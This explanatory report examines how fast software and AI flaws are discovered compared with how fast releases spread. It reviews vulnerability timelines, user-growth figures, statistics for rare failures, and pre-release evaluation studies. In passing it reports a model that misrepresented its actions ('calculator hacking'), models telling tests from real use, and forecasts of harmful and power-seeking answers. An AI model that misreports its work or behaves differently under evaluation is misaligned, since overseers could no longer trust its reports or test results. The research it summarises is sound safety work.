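# How Fast Software and AI Failures Are Discovered Compared with How Fast Releases Spread

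## How fast releases reach people, and what counts as discovery

Makers test software and AI models before release, but some faults appear only once many people use the product in ways no tester tried. Everyone who uses the release is exposed to such a fault until someone notices it and the maker fixes it. The harm done in the meantime depends on how fast the release spreads and how fast people discover the fault. Releases now spread very quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a billion weekly users in under four years, and a change to the model behind it can reach most of them within a day. Discovery times vary far more, from minutes for some crashes to years for some security holes in widely used code.

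In this report, *reach* is the number of people or systems using a release at a given time. *Exposure* is the total use the release has had so far, measured in units that suit the product, such as queries, user-days or miles driven. The *discovery delay* is the time from release until someone able to act recognises a flaw or a harm. The *repair delay* is the time from discovery until the fix protects most users.

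"Able to act" means able to help the people at risk. The maker can do this, as can a regulator or a researcher who will report the flaw. By this definition, a user who gets a bad answer and ignores it has not discovered the flaw, and neither has a thief who finds a way in and keeps it secret.

More use shortens some discovery delays but not others. A fault that occurs once in a million uses will turn up sooner in a product with more users. But an illness that takes ten years to develop will take just as long however many people are exposed, and a thief who finds a flaw can keep it secret even in a product with a billion users.

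### The timeline of a flaw

Security researchers have the most worked-out account of these dates. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) described the states a vulnerability can pass through: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. They count a vulnerability as born only once the software containing it is deployed. Scripting means writing a program that lets unskilled people carry out the attack. Death comes when so few systems remain open to attack that the flaw hardly matters. Birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can then follow in any order.

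One case is phf, a small program that shipped with two common web servers in the 1990s and allowed outsiders to run commands on the machine. Jennifer Myers, who found the flaw, posted the details on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations published instructions for correcting it. The first known attack script appeared in June. Reported break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998. These figures include only the break-ins that victims chose to report, so the true pattern may be different, but most of the recorded break-ins came after the flaw had been discovered and a fix published.

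A later framework split the timeline more finely, into nine dates, and its designers noted that companies seldom publish them. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, checked how far that still holds. They gathered the open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. The table lists the main events and the share of those vulnerabilities for which they could find a date.

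| Event | Who knows by then | Share with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw introduced | Usually nobody | None |
| First found | The finder | 9.6% |
| Known to the maker | The finder and the maker | None |
| Public | Anyone who looks | 98.1% |
| Fixed | Anyone who follows the updates | 15.7% |
| Fix in use | Each organisation, for its own machines | None |

Even the 9.6% makes the record look better than it is. All but one of those "discovery" dates come from Red Hat, which packages and distributes other people's software, and they give the day Red Hat learned of the flaw. Someone else may have known for months. The dates of first attack have a similar problem, because most of them give the day a catalogue of exploited flaws added an entry. The American agency CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 attack dates that fall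 on days like this, when a catalogue added a backlog of entries, and they point out that the attacks began earlier, often by years.

"Discovered" can mean the day an unknown attacker found the flaw, the day a researcher found it, the day the maker heard of it or the day the public did. The choice of date moves time between the discovery delay, which runs from release to discovery, and the repair delay, which runs from discovery to repair. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces the public record of a flaw in Apache James, a mail server. The corrected version appeared in a software repository on 19 October 2017. The Apache project announced it late that evening, and the release reached the code-sharing site GitHub the next morning. If discovery is dated from the public announcement, the repair seems to have taken no time, though the developers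 must have known of the flaw for long enough to write the correction. The fix came before the disclosure in 268 of the study's 312 cases, and the disclosure came first in only 19. Public dates therefore tend to make the discovery delay look longer than it was and the repair delay shorter, without changing the total time from release to repair.

"Fixed" is also ambiguous, because a developer can correct the source code weeks before publishing a version that contains the correction. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counts 106 vulnerabilities in shared Java libraries, a little under a fifth of its sample, that became public in the main American database before a corrected version was available. Projects that depended on those libraries then waited weeks to months for a version they could install. Sometimes the first bug report was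 public, so attackers could learn of the vulnerability at the same time as the library's developers.

A published fix protects users only after they install it. *The Attack of the Clones* followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs across 8.4 million computers. Some machines had a second copy of the same program, or another program that shared the faulty code, and their owners typically believed they had already patched the flaw. The repair delay therefore has to be measured up to the point when most users are protected. The day the maker publishes a fix is easier to look up, but it can come long before that.

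The same sequence applies to an AI model, but the sensible starting date is the day the maker put that version into service, because the flaw may be a tendency that nobody wrote and that isn't in any line of code.

### Exposure before repair

With these dates settled, the quantity of most interest is the exposure that accumulates before the repair. Write N(t) for reach on day t after release, D for the discovery delay and R for the repair delay, both in days. Then

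exposure before repair = N(1) + N(2) + … + N(D + R)

Adding up the number of people using the release on each day from release to repair gives a total in user-days. Multiplying each day's figure by the average number of uses per person that day, then adding the results, gives the total number of queries or messages. Multiplying that total by the chance that a single use does harm gives a rough expected number of harmful uses.

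The formula leaves out a tail of users who remain exposed after the repair delay ends, because that delay ends when most users have the fix, and some never install it. In the phf case, this tail accounted for nearly all of the exposure. A *hosted model*, which runs on its provider's servers, has almost no tail because the provider replaces the model for everyone. An *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, may have an endless tail because nobody can recall the copies.

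### How fast products have grown

ChatGPT is the standard example of fast growth, and its growth is unusually well documented. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the company's own records, reports more than a million registered users by 5 December. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). OpenAI counted just over 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and 700 million by the end of July 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. ChatGPT reached a billion in August 2026. By 2 November the company was putting the number at 1.2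 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

Facebook took far longer. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, had a million users by the end of that year and reached 100 million in August 2008, according to the Associated Press's (2012) list of its milestones. In October 2012, Zuckerberg announced in *One Billion People on Facebook* (2012) that it had reached a billion. In the table, the months to a billion users come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which counts from each product's launch. The 100 million figures for Instagram and TikTok come from *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

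| Service | Launch | Months to 100 million | Months to 1 billion | Unit of the billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 | 54 | 103 | monthly users |
| Instagram | October 2010 | about 30 | 92 | monthly users |
| TikTok | September 2017 | about 9 | 49 | monthly users |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 2 | 44 | weekly users |
| Gemini (Google) | March 2023 | no figure | about 41 | monthly users |
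| Meta AI | September 2023 | no figure | 20 | monthly users |

The last column matters because a monthly count includes everyone who used the product at least once in the month, so it is always at least as large as the weekly count, which is at least as large as the daily one. When ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, it had about 13 million on an average day, as ITIF notes. An estimate of user-days based on the monthly figure would be nearly eight times too high. The unit also affects when a product reaches a milestone. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months by UBS's estimate, but OpenAI's weekly count was only a little above 100 million after a year.

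Three different counts of OpenAI's users reached a billion in the summer of 2026, each measuring something different. In June, the market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). On 31 July, OpenAI announced a billion "active users", which CTV News explained covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. ChatGPT's own weekly count passed a billion in August. All three figures are correct, but combining them would give a false growth curve. Companies' own counts can also be well above outside estimates. In May, Google reported 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

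Chatterji and colleagues expect their ChatGPT user totals to be somewhat higher than the number of distinct people, because one person may have two accounts, and someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in is counted again after clearing the browser's cookies. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), there is no reliable public estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion figure represents.

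Download totals are a weak measure of how many people use a release. They never fall, even when people stop using the software, and they include repeat downloads by the same person. They are an even weaker measure for open-weight models, because a single download may sit unused on a student's laptop or run a service with a million customers.

Exposure can also grow faster than the number of users, because people who stay tend to use a product more. ChatGPT's weekly users rose a little more than fourfold in the year to August 2025, according to company figures reported in Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year*. Messages on its consumer plans rose nearly sixfold, from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. OpenAI studied individual subscribers and free users and found that they sent about 50% more messages a day six months after sign-up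 than in their first month, according to its finance chief (Friar, *The Work Now Within Reach*, 2026).

### New products and pushed updates

These curves all describe products that had to attract users, but many releases go to people who are already users. When a company adds a feature to an existing app or replaces the model behind a service, the release can reach all or nearly all of those users from the start. Meta AI's growth to a billion users in 20 months owes much to its place inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Gemini was helped by its place on Android phones. Even those figures understate the speed, since they count people who tried the assistant, which was on their screens before they used it. With a hosted model, users install nothing, and their next question goes to the new version. Friar describes this as a commercial strength because new capabilities have "a direct route to customers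 through products they already use". New faults reach customers by the same route, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the security company CrowdStrike's update of July 2024.

How many people a flaw affects before it is fixed depends heavily on the shape of the adoption curve. Suppose a new product's daily users grow at a steady rate from zero to 13 million over its first 60 days, roughly the level ChatGPT had reached after two months. Someone recognises a flaw in the product on day 10, and a fix protects users by day 14, when the product has about 3 million daily users. Exposure before the fix is the area under the curve, which is half of 14 days times 3 million users, or about 21 million user-days.

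Now suppose the product already has its 13 million daily users, and the company releases an update with the same flaw to all of them at once. With the same people looking for the flaw and the same 14 days to repair, exposure is 14 times 13 million, or 182 million user-days, almost nine times as much as before.

Faster repair widens the ratio between the two products' exposure. If the whole process takes two days, the new product accumulates about 0.4 million user-days and the updated one 26 million, roughly 60 times as many. Under steady growth, exposure rises with the square of the time to repair, so halving that time cuts a new product's exposure by three quarters, compared with half for a pushed update. Real growth is not steady, and ChatGPT grew more slowly in its first days than over its first month, but a slow start only makes early exposure smaller. A new product's gradual growth acts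 as an unplanned *staged release*, the practice of widening access in steps with a check before each one. A pushed update has this protection only if the company builds it in.

ChatGPT was handling more than three billion messages a day in August 2025, or about 125 million an hour. Even if OpenAI had responded very quickly to a flawed model released to everyone that month, noticing the flaw within three hours and restoring the old model an hour later, the flawed model would have handled about 500 million messages. If the response had taken two weeks, the total would have been about 42 billion. Most flaws affect only a small share of messages, and an estimate of harm has to allow for that.

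### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that knowledge comes too late is older than any of these products. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can still control a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the other half of his argument, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

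Collingridge's two obstacles correspond only loosely to the discovery delay and the repair delay. He used "loss of control" to mean something broader than the time it takes to ship a patch. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control is lost as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology and groups form with an interest in keeping it. This is less of a problem for a plain software fault, since the provider of a hosted model can restore the previous version in hours. It is still a problem where the harm comes from ordinary use of the product, because the remedy may be to change or withdraw something that a billion people have come to rely on, which would be difficult even with a rollback.

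The knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma has probably become harder. Collingridge assumed an early period in which a technology was still small and society could learn about it without great harm or expense. Facebook allowed such a period, whether or not anyone used it well, because it took four and a half years to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT reached that number in about two months, and a model released to an existing user base has almost no such period.

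Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, rather than better predictions. Genus and Stirling complain that authors who cite his dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his argument. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong, and limiting how far a technology becomes entrenched. He also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid large mistakes with a new one before anyone understands it in detail. By the same reasoning, a system of many small units leaves more room for correction than one of a few very large units. A single model that answers a billion people a week is a very large unit. It is easy to replace, which fits Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions, but all of its users are exposed to a flaw until somebody finds it.

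## How many uses it takes to reveal a rare failure

A fault that appears once in a million uses will usually stay hidden until people have used the product about a million times. Testers seldom make that many attempts before a release. A service with three billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's level in August 2025, handles a million in about half a minute. Someone still has to notice the failure and report it, which adds to the delay.

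### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose each use of a product has the same small chance p of failing, and that one use has no influence on the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each use has an independent chance p of triggering a fault, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears on average once in a million uses, a million uses give a 63% chance of seeing it, and three million give a 95% chance. Butler and Finelli start from this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, their analysis of software that controls aircraft and reactors.

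A tester can also use the formula to interpret a run with no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n. By this *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

After 10,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At three billion messages a day, that rate would cause 900,000 failures a day.

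| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 queries show it | Failures a day at 3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 30 |

The tester can rule out a fault that appears once in a thousand queries, but 99 out of 100 such tests would miss a one-in-a-million fault. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a day, the tester would need nine billion queries without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic. These figures hold only if the test queries resemble real ones and the tester recognises every failure.

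According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), someone who knows nothing about a program in advance, and watches it run for a while without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. More generally, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count queries instead of hours, then after 10,000 queries without a failure, there is a one in two chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures, and about one chance in 300,000 that a day's three billion will be.

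Grounds for confidence other than testing have to be very strong to make much difference. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it before the test began. A good record with earlier products adds less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is 11/12. Even that estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two programs are.

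### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Testing also gets less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the expected wait for the next failure was 289. By the 130th, it had run almost twelve times as long, 74,364 units, but the expected wait was less than four times as long, at 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up and get fixed first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

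Real software contains many of these rare faults. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises a 1984 study by Edward Adams of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would make a given installation fail less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. No single customer could have expected to encounter a particular one of these faults, but IBM could hear about them because many customers ran the same software. Among 5,000 installations, a fault that each would encounter once in 5,000 years appears about once a year.

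Ladkin then argues that, since testing cannot find these faults, it can deal with the causes of at most two-thirds of failures. That doesn't follow, because a third of the reported faults need not produce a third of the failures. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years adds very little to a customer's total. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe Adams's result as showing that a small proportion of the hidden faults causes most failures in use. If so, testing can prevent most failures while leaving many rare faults in place. How much those faults matter depends mainly on how bad a single failure would be.

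Faults found before release also provide little information about the ones that remain. Fenton and Neil report a study of two releases of a large commercial system, in which almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that gave almost no trouble in use. This may be because testers had examined those modules thoroughly and neglected others, but there were no records of testing effort to check this against.

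Safety engineers ran into the problem early because their requirements were so strict. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify a similar figure, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, by running the software until it failed once. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

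Ten million copies of a mass-market product running around the clock would accumulate the same number of hours in about six weeks. Widespread use of a popular release therefore amounts to a test that no laboratory could run, but customers are then the ones who encounter the failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether a developer could shorten the test by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The calculation also assumes that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't seems to be another long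 run without failures.

Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Looking back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has moved the limit. They add that they never meant to set a fixed number, because what a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. But once long tests are easy to run, more of the doubt is about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. Similarly, a developer can generate a million answers from a language model fairly easily, but has to rely on another program to check them.

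### How many failures happen before the repair

A small model built for this report leaves out a good deal, but it shows how the number of users affects the number of failures before discovery and the number during the repair.

Suppose a service handles u uses a day and each use fails with probability p, giving up failures a day. Users report a share q of the failures, so the maker receives upq reports a day. The maker recognises the fault after m reports, which takes m/(upq) days on average. That is the discovery delay, and multiplying it by the number of failures a day gives m/q failures before discovery. The maker then takes L days to protect users, during which another upL failures occur. Altogether,

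expected failures before repair = m/q + upL

The number of failures before discovery doesn't depend on how heavily a product is used. If one failure in a thousand leads to a report and the maker needs 20 reports, about 20,000 failures will happen first, whether that takes a week or decades. The number of failures during the repair, however, grows in proportion to use.

The calculation below assumes that the failure rate is one in a million, one failure in 1,000 is reported, 20 reports are needed and the repair takes four days.

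| | 3 billion uses a day | 3 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 3,000 | 3 |
| Reports | 3 a day | about 1 a year |
| Time to the 20th report | about 7 days | about 18 years |
| Failures before discovery | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures during repair | 12,000 | 12 |
| Total | 32,000 | 20,012 |

A thousand times as much use shortens the discovery delay a thousandfold but does not reduce the number of failures before discovery. The total is higher in the large service because more failures occur there during the four days of repair. An individual user is still much safer in the large service, because each message carries the same risk in both services but the risk ends after 11 days in the large one.

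Hardly any AI model stays in service for 18 years. A small provider would more likely replace the model after about a year. By then it would have had about 1,100 failures and only one report, so it would never learn of the fault. A thousand small services running the same model would together get as much use as the large one. If each waited for its own 20 reports, together they would have more than a million failures in a year without any of them discovering the fault. If they pooled their reports, they would find it in a week. This qualifies the case for many small units over a few very large ones, because small units are easier to correct only if someone knows about the fault.

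The earlier comparison between a growing product and a pushed update assumed that discovery took ten days in both cases. If discovery instead takes a certain number of reports, the way use grows over time matters less. The update reaches that number sooner, but both products will have had about the same number of failures by then. The update still does more harm during the repair, when all of its users are exposed.

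Whether faster repair or better reporting prevents more failures depends on the size of the service and how common the fault is. In the small service, cutting the repair from four days to two would prevent six failures out of 20,012. Getting users to report one failure in 100, instead of one in 1,000, would prevent 18,000. In the large service, the faster repair would prevent 6,000 failures and the better reporting 18,000. With a more common fault, faster repair matters more. If one message in a thousand failed, the large service would receive the 20 reports it needs within ten minutes, then have 12 million failures during the four-day repair. Trying a release on a small share of users first reduces the failures during repair but not the number needed for discovery.

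The threshold also depends on how serious the failure is. After a death, one report may be enough to make a company act (m = 1), and the relatives will very probably make it (q close to 1). Discovery then takes about one failure, and nearly all the remaining harm comes from slow repair. In the model, discovery takes the most failures when faults are moderately harmful and easy to dismiss, because users report few of them and the company waits for many reports before acting.

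### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every report clearly points to one particular fault. A real service constantly receives complaints about many things, and 20 about a new fault may not stand out from the rest. Having more users does not solve this, because complaints about everything else increase too. If a team investigates only when total complaints rise by 10%, it will never investigate a fault that raises them by 1%. To notice such a fault, someone has to sort the complaints finely enough to separate out the new kind, and the rarer the fault is, the more reports they have to sort.

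Failures also come in clusters. A business might send the same badly handled request to a model a million times overnight with nobody reading the answers, which adds a million failures and no reports. A particular date or an outside event can set off the same fault everywhere at once, so that all the harm happens before anyone can react. The formula may still be right on average over many faults, but the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

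A backup system helps less than one would hope. Littlewood and Strigini discuss safety systems in which separate teams write two versions of a program so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Even when the teams work independently, the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. A company that uses one language model to check another's answers should expect similar overlap in their failures.

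The failure rate can change as people find new uses for a product. Butler and Finelli note that their calculations get harder if p varies over time, because the tester must then estimate it separately for each period. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's models. The typical rate changed more from week to week under a single model than when OpenAI replaced one model with the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during those months.

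The most serious gap is harms that nobody reports. As q approaches zero, the number of failures before discovery grows without limit. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, and someone who enjoys flattery may rate the answer well. In these cases, more use only adds harm unless somebody looks for the fault without waiting for user reports.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

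One way to find rare failures is to get more information from the tests that developers already run. Evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and a tester usually records only whether each answer was acceptable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this discards useful information. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that got a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. That chance can be measured, and it is much higher for some queries than for others.

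A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a model's answer to it shows a specified behaviour. A tester can estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. When the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can calculate the probability more quickly from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that sentence.

The method forecasts the highest elicitation probabilities because the few queries that have them pose most of the danger. E(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value is roughly E(1,000). If a service receives 100,000 queries of the same kind, the highest value will probably be near E(100,000), which the test was too small to show.

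To estimate it, Jones and colleagues first turn each elicitation probability E into a score, −log(−log E), which rises as E rises. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions, they follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume that the scores follow one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score s falls in a nearly straight line once s is large:

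log(share of queries above s) ≈ a·s + b, with a negative

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the point where the share is 1/n, and converts the score at that point back into a probability, E(n). Because the score takes two logarithms, the result is a power law, so −log E(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has more than a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour each time it is sent, and one in 1,000 has more than a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives −4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about −3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have roughly a one in 2,400 chance, compared with one in a million for the worst query in the test.

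For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used a small set of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a large set was to produce a given harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the set sizes and models they tried.

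A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same set of forecasts of which 72% came within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method fits a line to only ten points, so its result depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The obvious alternative, fitting a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

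A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse because it counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions as a success. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs such as health or sales assistant, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make it choose a power-seeking answer. Those forecasts were close, but the model was only picking between two options in a written scenario, so its choices may be a poor guide to what it would do in practice.

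The method also gives the combined risk from many different queries. If each query i has its own elicitation probability E_i and gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − E_i) over all queries. This extends the formula for n uses to queries with different probabilities. The combined risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer, so a developer who blocks only the worst queries may leave much of the risk in place.

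One large gap between these results and a public service is scale. The biggest deployment in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while three billion queries is more than three million times 900. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended that far, but nobody has checked, and in one of their applications the forecasts drifted upwards as they reached further ahead.

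The other step is to assume that test queries and real queries are random draws from the same distribution. But people who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users bring new tasks to a more capable model. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or running a small trial with real users, which would help with everyday queries but much less with attackers who have not yet seen the model.

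Researchers have since tried to measure rare behaviour more efficiently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of one particular rare answer by using the numbers inside a model to guide its sampling. Such estimates could give the Gumbel method better starting points. *PosteriorBench* (2026) instead covers ways to produce realistic examples of a known rare behaviour without generating vast numbers of ordinary conversations. None of the earlier training methods it compared did better than simply generating conversations until enough examples turned up, then training a copy of the model on them. That method still requires knowing what to look for and generating many conversations to find the first examples.

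*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates research on rare inputs from research on rare outputs that a model produces by chance. A developer can reproduce a failure from one good report if a particular question reliably triggers it, but if the failure is a rare chance output, the developer may ask the same question a hundred times and see nothing wrong.

### Replaying real conversations

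Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make test queries match real use by taking them from past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

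Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to treat them as a test. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real use.

The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they got the direction right 84% of the time. Overall, they were not clearly better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely moved. The largest miss for GPT-5.4, by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7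 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay did not reproduce the model's working conditions closely enough.

Calculator hacking is also a fault that users would seldom report, since the answer may look normal. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that a replay would have revealed it before release. In the model above, a program that checks every reply can raise q from almost 0 to nearly 1 before any user is exposed. But this is only one fault, and a fairly common one, so we can't infer much from it about how well the method would find others.

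Replaying old conversations still cannot reliably detect rare faults. The study set its detection threshold for new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, or one in 33,000. At three billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would occur almost 90,000 times. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. They propose choosing conversations that are more likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for that choice, which would reveal rarer faults with the same number of replies. But old conversations contain few requests for things the old model could not do, so replaying more of them may never reveal a fault in one of the new model's new abilities.

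## How long security flaws stay hidden in widely used software

Heavy use exposes rare faults because people run into them, but ordinary use hardly ever triggers most security flaws. In March 2012, OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web, released a version containing a flaw later named Heartbleed. It let a stranger read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. Triggering it required sending a short test message that misstated its own length, which no normal browser does. Two years of heavy traffic had not exposed the flaw when researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately in spring 2014. By then it affected about half a million web servers, according to the survey firm Netcraft.

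In the model of failures before repair, p was the chance that a single use fails. For a flaw like Heartbleed, p is practically zero among honest users, so having a thousand times as many of them doesn't speed up discovery. Attackers do trigger the flaw, but they don't report it, and the server keeps running normally. People find such flaws by looking for them, either by reading the code or by deliberately feeding it malformed data. Popular software attracts more of this searching, but the correlation is weak.

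### Dating a flaw from its repair

The age of a security flaw is hard to measure because nobody records the day they write one. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) matched 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, written mainly in C or C++, to the changes that fixed them, then worked backwards from those fixes. They define a flaw's *lifetime* as the time from the change that introduced it to the change that removed it. This is a little longer than the discovery delay because it also includes the time before the flawed code was released and the time developers spent writing the fix.

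Each project's code history shows when each line was last changed. The researchers looked up the previous change to every line that a fix removed, and to the lines around most additions. The lines in one fix usually trace back to several earlier changes, so the researchers averaged the dates of those changes, weighting each date by the number of lines that traced back to it. If four lines trace back to 2012 and one to 2017, the estimate is 2013.

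They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced: 885 in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), 226 in the browser Chromium and 60 in the Apache web server. The estimates were on average 117 days too long. The method is poor for a single flaw because its errors have a standard deviation of 933 days, but most of the errors cancel out in a large group. With 100 flaws, the margin of error on the average is about 176 days either way. An earlier method, which used the most recent of the possible changes, gave estimates that were on average 347 days too short.

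The method produced lifetimes for 5,436 of the vulnerabilities. The mean was 1,501 days, just over four years, and the median just under three.

| Project | What it does | Mean lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | video processing | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU | machine emulator | 4.8 | 4.3 |
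| Wireshark | network analysis | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache httpd | web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| PostgreSQL | database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | encryption | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | web programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
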